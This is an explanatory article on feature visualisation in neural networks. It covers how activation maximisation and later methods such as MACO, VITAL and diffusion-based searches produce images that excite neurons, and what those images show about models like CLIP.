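# Feature visualisation: finding the inputs that most excite a neuron, and its limits in vision-language models

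## Neurons, activations and the CLIP model

Feature visualisation is a method for studying artificial neural networks. A researcher picks one unit in a trained network, searches for an image that maximises the unit's output, and examines that image for clues to what the unit detects. The term also refers to the synthetic pictures the method produces. Researchers developed the method mainly on networks that sort photographs into categories. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, then applied it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They reported units that respond to one subject, such as Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and written words. People disagree about how much the synthetic pictures establish about a network, partly because they mean different things when they say that a unit "encodes" something.

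### What a neuron computes

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new set, and the last layer gives the result, such as a score for every category. A neuron is one unit in a layer. Together with the layers before it, a neuron acts as a function that takes an image and returns a single number, called the neuron's activation for that image.

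Inside, the arithmetic is short. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, took apart neuron by neuron, every neuron forms a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and passes it through a function called the ReLU (rectified linear unit):

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*, and then *a* = max(0, *z*)

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations in the previous layer, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. An earlier neuron excites the later one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative. The ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Sums of −5 and −500 therefore both become zero, so researchers often look at the pre-activation *z* to see how close an inactive neuron came to firing.

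In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curved lines of a particular orientation. Its average pre-activation is about −200, and it fires in 11% of cases. When it fires, it mostly fires weakly, because the probability of an activation falls exponentially with its size. The inputs that excite a neuron most are therefore very unusual for that neuron, which affects what we can conclude from them.

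Most layers in an image network are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the image. One set of weights therefore produces a whole grid of activations, called a channel. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) use "neuron" only for a channel at a single position, and they made most of their pictures for entire channels. The CLIP study uses "neuron" more loosely, for a whole channel.

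### Why people ask what a neuron encodes

The question of which inputs most excite a neuron comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain angle. Neuroscientists call such inputs the cell's preferred stimuli. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present the machine-learning methods as the same technique applied to artificial neurons.

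A further reason to ask what neurons detect in artificial networks is that nobody designs them by hand. Training adjusts millions of weights until the network does its task well, and people have to work out afterwards what the intermediate numbers represent. Olah and colleagues argue that if one knew what the neurons in two neighbouring layers detect, one could read the weights between them as a small algorithm. For example, a circle detector might add up the outputs of curve detectors. This is only possible if the neurons detect something a person can name, and Olah and colleagues concede that researchers disagree about whether such neurons are typical. Some take them for granted, while others think the reported cases are misreadings.

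*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out that a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own neuron, or even a direction at right angles to all the others. (A "grandmother cell" is neuroscience's name for a hypothetical cell that fires for only one person or thing.) So some neurons may respond to several unrelated things, and some concepts may have no neuron. OpenAI gives an example of a concept without a neuron in its summary of the CLIP study. The model could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron.

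### Three claims in one phrase

An imaginary neuron has an activation of 40 for photographs of fire engines, 12 for almost anything else that is red, and zero for everything else. Does it encode fire engines?

Suppose fire engines excite a neuron most, but tomatoes, stop signs and red jumpers also set it off. The neuron is not selective for fire engines, and because the other objects are far more common, they account for most of its activity. Its activations alone also don't show whether the network uses it to represent fire engines. Later layers might use it only when they score ripe fruit. Or every weight leading out of it might be close to zero, in which case it could detect fire engines perfectly and make no difference to the network's output.

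A claim about a neuron may concern its maximum (which inputs excite it most), its selectivity (whether other inputs also excite it) or its use (how it affects the network's output). Strongly activating inputs are evidence about the maximum. Testing selectivity requires sampling inputs across the whole range of activations, including the weak ones. Testing use requires following the neuron's outgoing weights, or changing its activation and observing the output. Much of the argument over feature visualisation comes from treating evidence about the maximum as evidence about the other two.

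The images that most excite a neuron can be hard to interpret, because an image has many properties and only some of them affect the neuron. Many of the photographs that most excite the curve neuron in InceptionV1 show clocks. Cammarata and colleagues argue that it is not a clock detector, since plain synthetic arcs push its activation up to 24 standard deviations above the average. They also split the claim that the neuron detects curves into three questions, asking whether the firing is caused by curves themselves or by something that merely accompanies them, whether the neuron responds to curves of many kinds, and whether it responds to anything else. *Zoom In* includes use by other neurons among its seven kinds of evidence, checking whether the neurons that draw on a curve detector are ones that would need curves, such as detectors for circles and spirals.

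Neuroscientists have the same trouble with the word "represents". *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) cites survey work in which they reported high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence for representation. It sorts such findings under sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Specificity here is close to selectivity and means that most variation in the response occurs only when the feature itself changes. In the most permissive usage, the lowest of the levels in *Use and usability* (2026), any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. A person's heart rate, for example, represents their excitement. By that standard nearly every neuron in a vision network represents nearly everything in the picture, so the stronger claims are more worth debating.

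Researchers have two ways to find the inputs that most excite a neuron. They can run a large collection of existing images through the network and keep the ones that produce the highest activations, called dataset examples. They can also synthesise an image, usually by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to raise the activation. This is called activation maximisation.

### How CLIP works

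CLIP is a vision-language model, a model trained on images and text together. It only scores how well a picture and a piece of text fit each other, whereas some vision-language models answer questions in text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. To get wide coverage, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from common words in the English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each query.

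CLIP has two halves, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a caption. For the image half, Radford and colleagues tried five sizes of ResNet (a convolutional network) and three sizes of vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text half is a transformer of the kind used in language models, with 63 million parameters at its base size. At the end of each half, a linear map gives the image and text vectors the same number of entries, and the model rescales each vector to a geometric length of 1. The dot product of two such vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

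Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling right pairings from wrong ones. Take a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions. The model computes the dot product of every image with every caption, multiplies each by a scale factor that it also learns, and so fills an *N* × *N* table of scores *s*ᵢⱼ, with the true pairs on the diagonal. For image *i* the loss is

−log [ exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ],

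which is small when the true caption scores well above all the others. The same formula runs down the columns, so that each caption also has to pick out its image, and the final loss is the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. Each table thus held just over a billion scores, all but 32,768 of them for wrong pairings.

CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a crude baseline that ignored word order. Training that baseline to match images with captions instead made it another four times as efficient. Matching also affects what the neurons learn to detect, because it rewards the use of anything in the picture that narrows down the caption. On the internet, that includes famous faces, logos,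 places and lettering. The image side learned to read without anyone intending it to, and the author notes to the study by Goh and colleagues credit Alec Radford with first noticing this.

A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories that its makers never specified. The user puts each label into a sentence, such as "A photo of a boxer", and CLIP's text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. CLIP then picks the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's vector. The word "boxer" alone could mean a dog or an athlete, and putting labels in a sentence raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using the labels on its 1.28 million training photographs, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on those labels.

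Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP's text encoder in effect generates a classifier, because each label's vector is a set of weights on the image's vector. This gives a definite meaning to the claim that the model uses a neuron. In the ResNet versions, only one pooling step and a linear map separate the last convolutional layer from the final dot product, so we can estimate roughly how much a given neuron in that layer adds to a given label's score.

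Other groups quickly built successors to CLIP. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) lists ALIGN, BASIC and OpenCLIP among them, along with copies of CLIP trained on several other image collections. OpenCLIP is not independent of the original, because OpenAI's released CLIP models were used to filter its training data, the two billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B.

### The image side, and the human neurons behind the comparison

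Goh and colleagues studied the image side, mostly in one mid-sized ResNet, RN50x4, which takes about four times the computing of a ResNet-50. When they write that a neuron responds to text, they mean text in a picture, such as a photographed sign or a word that the researchers have drawn as an image (a rendered word). No caption enters the calculation. A neuron on the image side can react both to a photograph of a spider and to a picture of the word "spider", which is more surprising than the text side reacting to the word. They called such neurons multimodal.

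They took the term and the framing from an experiment on people. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began. In a first session each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a cell fire, and later showed the patient three to eight views of each subject. Of 993 units (some single cells, others small groups that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and a responsive unit reacted on average to only 2.8% of the pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to the same person, building, animal or object across different views.

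The famous case is a unit in one patient's hippocampus. It fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, the written string "Halle Berry", and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman. These images share no simple visual property. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person or object and its written name, and to no other name.

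Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that any cell codes for one thing alone. Some of their units responded to two different people, and half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a person can recognise. Their strongest reason was that if a cell fired for just one of the many thousands of things a person knows, a hundred or so pictures would be very unlikely to include it. Since they did find pictures that made cells fire, each cell probably also responds to things that were not shown. The researchers recorded the cells but did not alter them, so the experiment does not show whether the brain uses these responses.

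Most of these limits came from studying patients in hospital. Work on a trained network isn't confined to thirty-minute sessions, so researchers can run millions of images through CLIP and measure every neuron's response. Because they have all the weights, they can also calculate how to change each pixel in any picture to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly.

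## How an image is optimised to excite a neuron

Activation maximisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the input image to excite a chosen neuron. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), using small networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of photographs. They chose to search over all possible inputs rather than collect dataset examples, because with examples someone has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common.

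### The basic search

The search looks for

*x*\* = argmax *f*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *f*(*x*) is the neuron's activation, and "argmax" means the input at which *f* is largest. ‖*x*‖ is the geometric length of *x* (the square root of the sum of its squared values), and *ρ* is a fixed number. Without the length constraint, the search could increase many neurons' activations without limit just by making the pixel values larger.

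Erhan and colleagues used the pre-activation for *f*. The output of an inactive ReLU neuron usually stays at zero when the image changes slightly, so it would give the search no direction to follow.

A neuron that receives only two pixels, with weights 3 and 4 and no added constant, computes *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives an activation of 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and the best input, (0.6, 0.8), gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The activation is the dot product of the weights and the input, which for fixed lengths is largest when the two point the same way. The best input is therefore the weights (3, 4) divided by their length, √(9 + 16) = 5. As Erhan and colleagues note, the best input is a scaled copy of the weights for every neuron in a network's first layer.

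Deeper neurons have no such formula, and the search has to proceed in steps. At each step the computer calculates the gradient ∇*f*(*x*), a list with one number per pixel that gives how fast the activation rises as that pixel's value increases. It then moves the image a little way along the gradient:

*x* ← *x* + *ε*∇*f*(*x*)

The researcher chooses a small step size *ε*. After each step, the computer rescales the image to length *ρ*. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (1.3, 0.4), which rescales to about (0.96, 0.29) and raises the activation from 3 to 4.04. The next two steps raise it to 4.56 and then 4.80, as the input approaches (0.6, 0.8).

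Erhan and colleagues started from noise, drawing each pixel at random between 0 and 1. They set *ρ* to the average length of the images in their collection and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. Later researchers often fix the number of steps instead. *Feature Visualization*, for example, shows a search that starts from noise and ends after 2,048 steps.

This procedure only moves towards higher activation, so it can get stuck at a local maximum, an input that excites the neuron more than any nearby input but less than the best one. Suppose a later neuron adds the outputs of two ReLU units, one with weights (3, 4) and the other with weights (−3, 0). Its highest activation is still 5, at (0.6, 0.8), where the second unit outputs zero. At (−1, 0) the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs 3, and any small move to another input of length 1 lowers the total. A search that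 starts close to (−1, 0) ends there, with an activation of 3 and a picture very different from the one that excites the neuron most.

The usual precaution is to run the optimisation from several starting points. Erhan and colleagues used nine random starts per neuron and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for neurons in the third layer. They also fed each neuron's best pattern to the other neurons and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the neurons they came from. But when they moved from 12 × 12 pixel patches to 20 × 20, the different starts no longer led to a single optimum. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because the images were so simple.

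The choice of *f* also affects the picture. A classifier's output neurons produce a raw score for each category, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The probability of "volcano" rises when its own score rises, but also when every other score falls. *Feature Visualization* recommends maximising raw scores because they gave better-looking pictures, though it leaves open why. Nguyen and colleagues see a case for maximising the probability, because an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the neuron for "impala" strongly too. The two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest neuron.

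### Why the bare search produces noise

For deep networks trained on photographs, the plain search usually produces an image that looks like television static. Nguyen and colleagues show one for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early image classifier, which labels the image a bell pepper although no person would. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not help. A long enough search tends to bring out some of what the neuron detects in real images, but noise still dominates.

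Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Changes too small to see in each number can add up to a large change in the activation, even if they don't form a shape. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but nothing in the formula for *x*\* favours images that look like photographs.

The noise also tends to be fine-grained. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, which the Fourier transform finds. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, but *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that the gradients of deep networks often have large high-frequency components. A search that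 follows the gradient therefore builds up fine-grained patterns.

*Feature Visualization* traces some of the high-frequency patterns in optimised images to the way convolutional networks shrink an image. For example, a layer might look at three neighbouring pixels at a time and move along by two, so that its windows cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two windows but pixel 4 falls in only one, so the gradient alternates between stronger and weaker values, which makes a checkerboard in two dimensions. The article says that this is only part of the explanation and that nobody fully understands the rest.

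These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. Nguyen and colleagues mention a picture of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich" after a small change. An adversarial search follows the gradient, as the bare search does, but starts from a photograph instead of random noise.

Strictly speaking, the noise is a correct answer, because it does excite the neuron. But most people who ask what a neuron detects want to know what it detects in the images the model will process in use, and to find that out researchers have to add something to the search.

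### Penalties, random shifts and rescaled frequencies

The oldest remedy subtracts a penalty from the activation:

*x*\* = argmax [ *f*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*) ]

The regulariser, *R*(*x*), is large for images that the researcher considers unnatural, and *λ* sets its weight. A common choice is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect, because it weakens high frequencies the most. Both approaches also suppress edges, which contain high frequencies too, so some researchers use a bilateral filter, which blurs the image but preserves edges.

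Adding a penalty to the two-pixel example changes the optimal image. If *R* is the difference between the two pixels and *λ* is 0.5, the quantity to maximise when the second pixel is brighter is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 0.5(*x*₂ − *x*₁) = 3.5*x*₁ + 3.5*x*₂. The optimum is now two equal pixels, about (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 4.95. The activation is only 1% lower than before, but someone looking at the image could wrongly conclude that the neuron weights both pixels equally.

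Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put this in terms of probability. Maximising *f*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*) is the same as maximising exp(*f*(*x*)) × exp(−*λR*(*x*)). The second factor acts as a prior, which describes how likely each image is before considering the neuron. If the prior favours smooth images, the resulting image will be smooth whether or not the neuron responds to smoothness.

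Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, so that the search has to find an image that excites the neuron on average over these versions. Noise that depends on the exact position of every pixel loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel or two, but a picture of a dog's ear still works. *Feature Visualization* reports that even small transformations work very well, especially together with a penalty on high frequencies. The method assumes that whatever the neuron detects survives these changes. That seems safe for small shifts, but large rotations would be a bad idea for InceptionV1's curve detectors, which respond to specific orientations.

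*Feature Visualization* adds preconditioning. The computer stores the image as wave strengths instead of pixel values, scaled so that all frequencies start with equal energy, and takes its steps in those coordinates. It also separates the colour channels, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs. These changes alter which direction is steepest, and therefore which of the many local maxima the search reaches. The maxima themselves stay the same, and high frequencies can still build up if gradient steps keep adding to them. Preconditioning is the mildest of the remedies, but its scaling is still based on knowledge about photographs.

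### A second network that draws the image

Pictures made with these remedies have cleaner textures but often lack overall structure. A search for "bell pepper" may produce several pieces of pepper scattered over the image instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, or changing each pixel separately may make it easier to add another patch of skin than to form a whole pepper.

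In 2016 some of the same researchers dealt with this by no longer optimising pixels at all. They trained a generator, a network *G* that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The codes came from one of CaffeNet's own layers. The generator learned to reconstruct a photograph from CaffeNet's activations for it, and a further part of the training rewarded realistic output. The search then looks for the best code *h*:

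*h*\* = argmax [ *f*(*G*(*h*)) − *R*(*h*) ]

The gradient passes back through the neuron's network, then through the generator to the code. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, so the images come out coherent. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, these images are clearly more lifelike than those from older methods, although the comparison is by eye.

When a generator trained on photographs draws the image, it is hard to tell which parts are due to the neuron and which to the generator. If the image shows a candle on a table, the table may be there because the neuron responds to tables or because the generator almost always draws one under a candle. The images also had little variety and looked much like the nine photographs that excited each neuron most.

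*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a scale from search with no regulariser, which produces adversarial noise, to dataset examples, which are completely realistic but bring back the problem of telling what in the picture excites the neuron. Generators are close to the dataset end. Pictures nearer that end are easier to read, but they also include more coincidental details from the photographs, such as the table under the candle.

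### MACO: fixing the spectrum

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted clear pictures of large networks without a generator. Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

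*φ*\* = argmax E[ *f*(*τ*(F⁻¹(*r*e^(*iφ*)))) ], where *r* is the average magnitude

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels, *τ* is a random transformation, and E is the average over such transformations. Because the magnitudes never change, high-frequency noise cannot build up, and there is no *λ* to tune. MACO needs only two transformations, random cropping and a little added noise. Fel and colleagues ran it for 256 steps.

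An example with two pixels shows when this works. The "waves" are the sum and the difference of the two values, and phase reduces to a choice of plus or minus. Suppose that in typical images the sum has magnitude 1.4 and the difference 0.2, so neighbouring pixels are nearly alike. Only four images meet the constraint, namely (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and their negatives. For a neuron with weights (3, 4), the search picks (0.6, 0.8), which is the true optimum. A neuron with weights (4, −3) responds to contrast between the pixels. Its true optimum is (0.8, −0.6), with an activation of 5, but the best image the constraint allows is (0.8, 0.6), with an activation of 1.4. Both pixels are bright in this image, so it does not show that the second one inhibits the neuron.

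Real images can vary in far more ways than this, but Fel and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. A network may rely on something rare in photographs, and a picture showing it might have to depart from the natural spectrum.

For pictures of a vision transformer's output categories, MACO's FID was 242, a modest improvement on the 258 of the preconditioned search in *Feature Visualization*. FID measures how far the statistics of a set of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The difference was larger when other classifiers labelled the pictures. VGG16, an older convolutional network, gave the intended label to 50% of MACO's pictures and 30% of the older method's, and EfficientNet did so for 63% and 25%. In an experiment with people, MACO's pictures helped them predict which images a unit preferred, while the older method's made no significant difference.

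Fel and colleagues also optimised images for FlexiViT, another vision transformer, without the cropping and added noise. This raised the category's score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less natural, worsening the FID from 208 to 325. The more natural pictures therefore excited the output neuron less than half as much, so they show its preferred input only among images of a certain type.

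### Matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses reference images instead of maximising the neuron's activation. For an output neuron, these are random photographs of its category, and for a neuron inside the network, they are the image patches that excite it most. The method then changes a synthetic image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of the reference images.

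To compare the two distributions, VITAL sorts the values in each and pairs the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 for the synthetic image and 2, 8 and 4 for a reference. The targets for the three positions are then 8, 2 and 4. The squared differences are 9, 1 and 1, and the search minimises their mean. The reference determines how many activations should be high, but not where they go. This discourages the repeated motifs typical of older methods, since an image with forty dog ears has far too many high values in the ear channel.

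A channel may be active in the reference images for reasons unrelated to the neuron, for example because the animals in them are standing on grass. For neurons inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron. If the patches that most excite a curve detector show clocks, only this weighting keeps the numerals out of the optimised image. The result therefore depends on how good the estimate is.

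Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well pictures matched a category name, to rate how well they matched patches that excite a neuron, and to describe pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. It had an advantage on the second because it fits its pictures to the same kind of patches. The descriptions are better evidence, because participants weren't told what the pictures were meant to show. Their descriptions of VITAL's pictures came closest to the right category. However, this task only used pictures of output categories, which have names. For a neuron inside a network, there is usually no correct word to compare the descriptions with.

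### Searching with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Researchers have recently used such models in place of the 2016 generator in two ways.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for the words of an image prompt. It starts with a sentence with blanks. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, fills the blanks, and Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence. The classifier under study processes the image. The search changes only some vectors placed in front of the sentence, which influence the words BERT predicts. The gradient has to travel back through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT, and on its own it was too weak. So DEXTER also records which word has worked best in each blank and trains the vectors to make BERT predict it.

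Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet categories and measured whether they activated the intended output. DEXTER's sentences scored 75.4 on average, on a scale where 100 appears to mean that every image did. The category's name alone, given to Stable Diffusion, scored 64.7. Nearly all of the gain came from categories where the classifier relies on incidental cues such as the background, for which DEXTER scored 63.0 and the name alone 43.1. Where the classifier relies on the object itself, the scores were close (87.9 and 86.4). DEXTER is most useful when a network has learned something that its labels don't mention. In one classifier, none of the five units most active for "dog sled" in the layer before the output involved a sled.

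In a user study, 100 people also compared pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the image regions that the classifier attended to. DiffExplainer is an earlier method that steers a diffusion model with vectors that don't have to correspond to words. People preferred DEXTER for matching the meaning or context and DiffExplainer for matching shape, texture and colour. This is roughly what one would expect, since DEXTER searches through sentences. Zhou and colleagues argue that methods of this type do well on a classifier's outputs, which have names, but can fail on units inside the network, because the patterns that excite them most often can't be named.

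Their own method, EnergyDPS, has no prompt. Each time the diffusion model removes some noise, it also makes an estimate of the finished image. EnergyDPS computes the activation for that estimate and nudges the image along the gradient. The aim is to draw images with probability

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the diffusion model's probability for the image, *s*(*x*) is the activation and *β* sets the strength of the nudge. With *β* = 1, an image whose activation is 2 higher than another's becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to it as before. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to *p*. The output is then a sample of fairly typical images that excite the unit, and no longer a single extreme one.

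They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 learned features of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. A learned feature is a direction across many neurons, picked out by a second network. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations, so that none could look better just by exciting the feature less. Four people and two AI models then rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common theme, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's average ratings were 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO. However, on one of two automatic measures of image quality, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored almost the same (6.78 and 6.75).

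Neither kind of score measures whether the theme is right. A diffusion model will produce a plausible picture whatever the feature detects, and raters can easily agree on what such a picture shows. Zhou and colleagues concede that their method may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model. DEXTER would be an odd choice for studying CLIP, because Stable Diffusion processes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so one half of CLIP would help generate the pictures used to explain the other half.

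### Vision transformers and the largest CLIP models

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a vector and has no convolutional channels to maximise. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore treat one position in that vector, combined over all patches, as the counterpart of a channel. They ran the same frequency-based search on three convolutional networks and on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. The transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to attention, which lets every patch use information from every other patch from the first layer onwards, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring positions.

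That may be right, but their experiment can't establish it. They judged the pictures by eye, and their transformer has 86 million weights, while their largest convolutional network has about 26 million. Size could explain the difference just as well as attention, and they report that the search gets harder as models grow.

Fel and colleagues have evidence that attention is not the only cause, since the older methods also fail on ResNet50V2, a deep convolutional network. They say the search needs more random transformations as models get deeper. *Feature Visualization* used about a dozen for older networks, but no number is enough for modern ones. Fel and colleagues also averaged the spectrum of the pictures optimised for a transformer over all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and found much more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have. Older networks such as VGG did not show this.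 Their tentative explanation is that preconditioning favours low frequencies at first, but in very deep networks the high frequencies catch up anyway.

The largest CLIP models of 2021 were poor candidates on both counts. One was a ResNet that uses about 64 times the compute of a ResNet-50, and the others were large vision transformers. MACO did not exist yet, and Fel and colleagues later found that the then-standard preconditioned search fails on such architectures. None of these experiments examined CLIP's image encoder, so the explanation for the larger models is an inference from networks of similar design. On the mid-sized ResNet that Goh and colleagues studied, preconditioned search still gave readable pictures.

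For the output categories of large transformers, VITAL now has the best scores. Görgün and colleagues made pictures for two sizes of patch and checked how often the network itself, and separately a CLIP model, gave each picture the intended label:

| Method | ViT-L/16, own label | ViT-L/16, CLIP's label | ViT-L/32, own label | ViT-L/32, CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned search | 25.3% | 1.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
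| MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 64.8% | – | 65.8% |

The figures for the first two methods are surprisingly low, because both methods try to maximise the category's score, yet the network usually assigned their pictures to another category. CLIP's labels are a fairer test because CLIP wasn't used to make the pictures. On ViT-L/16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures slightly more often than photographs. But VITAL uses statistics from photographs of the right category to make its pictures, so this result shows only that the category is recognisable in them, not what the output neuron responds to.

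There is less evidence on how well these methods work inside transformers. Fel and colleagues show MACO images for channels at several depths of FlexiViT, but they report scores only for output categories. Zhou and colleagues ran EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3. Görgün and colleagues leave CLIP's vision transformers to future work.

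## Searching for several kinds of image and for text

A plain search returns one picture, but many neurons respond to more than one kind of input. A classifier's output neuron for "grocery store" has to fire both for rows of fruit inside the shop and for the shopfront. Researchers call each kind of input a facet. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron is an extreme case, because its facets include photographs, comics and the written word "spider".

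### One picture for two facets

Take an imaginary grocery-store neuron that receives two numbers, *a* for the amount of fruit in a picture and *b* for the amount of shopfront. The input again has length 1, so *a*² + *b*² = 1. Suppose the neuron computes

*f* = max(5*a*, 4*b*)

If the search starts at (0.8, 0.6), 5*a* is 4 and 4*b* is 2.4. The gradient is (5, 0), so the search adds fruit until it reaches (1, 0), where the activation is 5. If it starts at (0.6, 0.8), 4*b* is larger (3.2 against 3), and the search ends at (0, 1), where the activation is 4. Each run shows only one facet. Repeating the search helps only if the researcher keeps all the results. Erhan and colleagues kept the one with the highest activation, which here would mean discarding the shopfront.

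If the neuron instead computes *f* = 5*a* + 4*b*, the search ends at about (0.78, 0.62) from every starting point, with an activation of about 6.4. The search has succeeded, because this is higher than either facet reaches alone, but the image is a jumble of fruit and shopfront that few photographs resemble.

Goh and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from inhibition between the units that detect each facet. If the fruit detector outputs 5*a* − 4*b* and the shopfront detector 4*b* − 5*a*, with negative values set to zero, the mixed picture gives a total of 1.4, while pure fruit still gives 5. A search would then favour one facet over the mixture.

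Mixtures do occur in practice. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) includes an image, optimised for one channel of Stable Diffusion, that mixes eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The channel's dataset examples are all animals, including dogs, cats and bears. The search raised the activation to 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, so a weak search doesn't explain the mixture. The paper treats the channel as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things, although one could equally call the different animals facets.

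### Starting from different photographs

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) changed the starting point of the search but kept its goal. For an output neuron of CaffeNet, they used the network's activations to place all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the neuron's category on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. They split the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel, and started a search from that blurry average. With *f* = max(5*a*, 4*b*), the equivalent is to start one search near (1, 0) and another near (0, 1).

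For "bell pepper", the method produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, green peppers on the plant and several other scenes. For "grocery store", it produced images of rows of fruit, a cashier and the front of the shop. CaffeNet gave "custard apple" or "fig" a higher probability than "grocery store" for some of the fruit images, so the same image can show one facet of one neuron's class and the main subject of another's.

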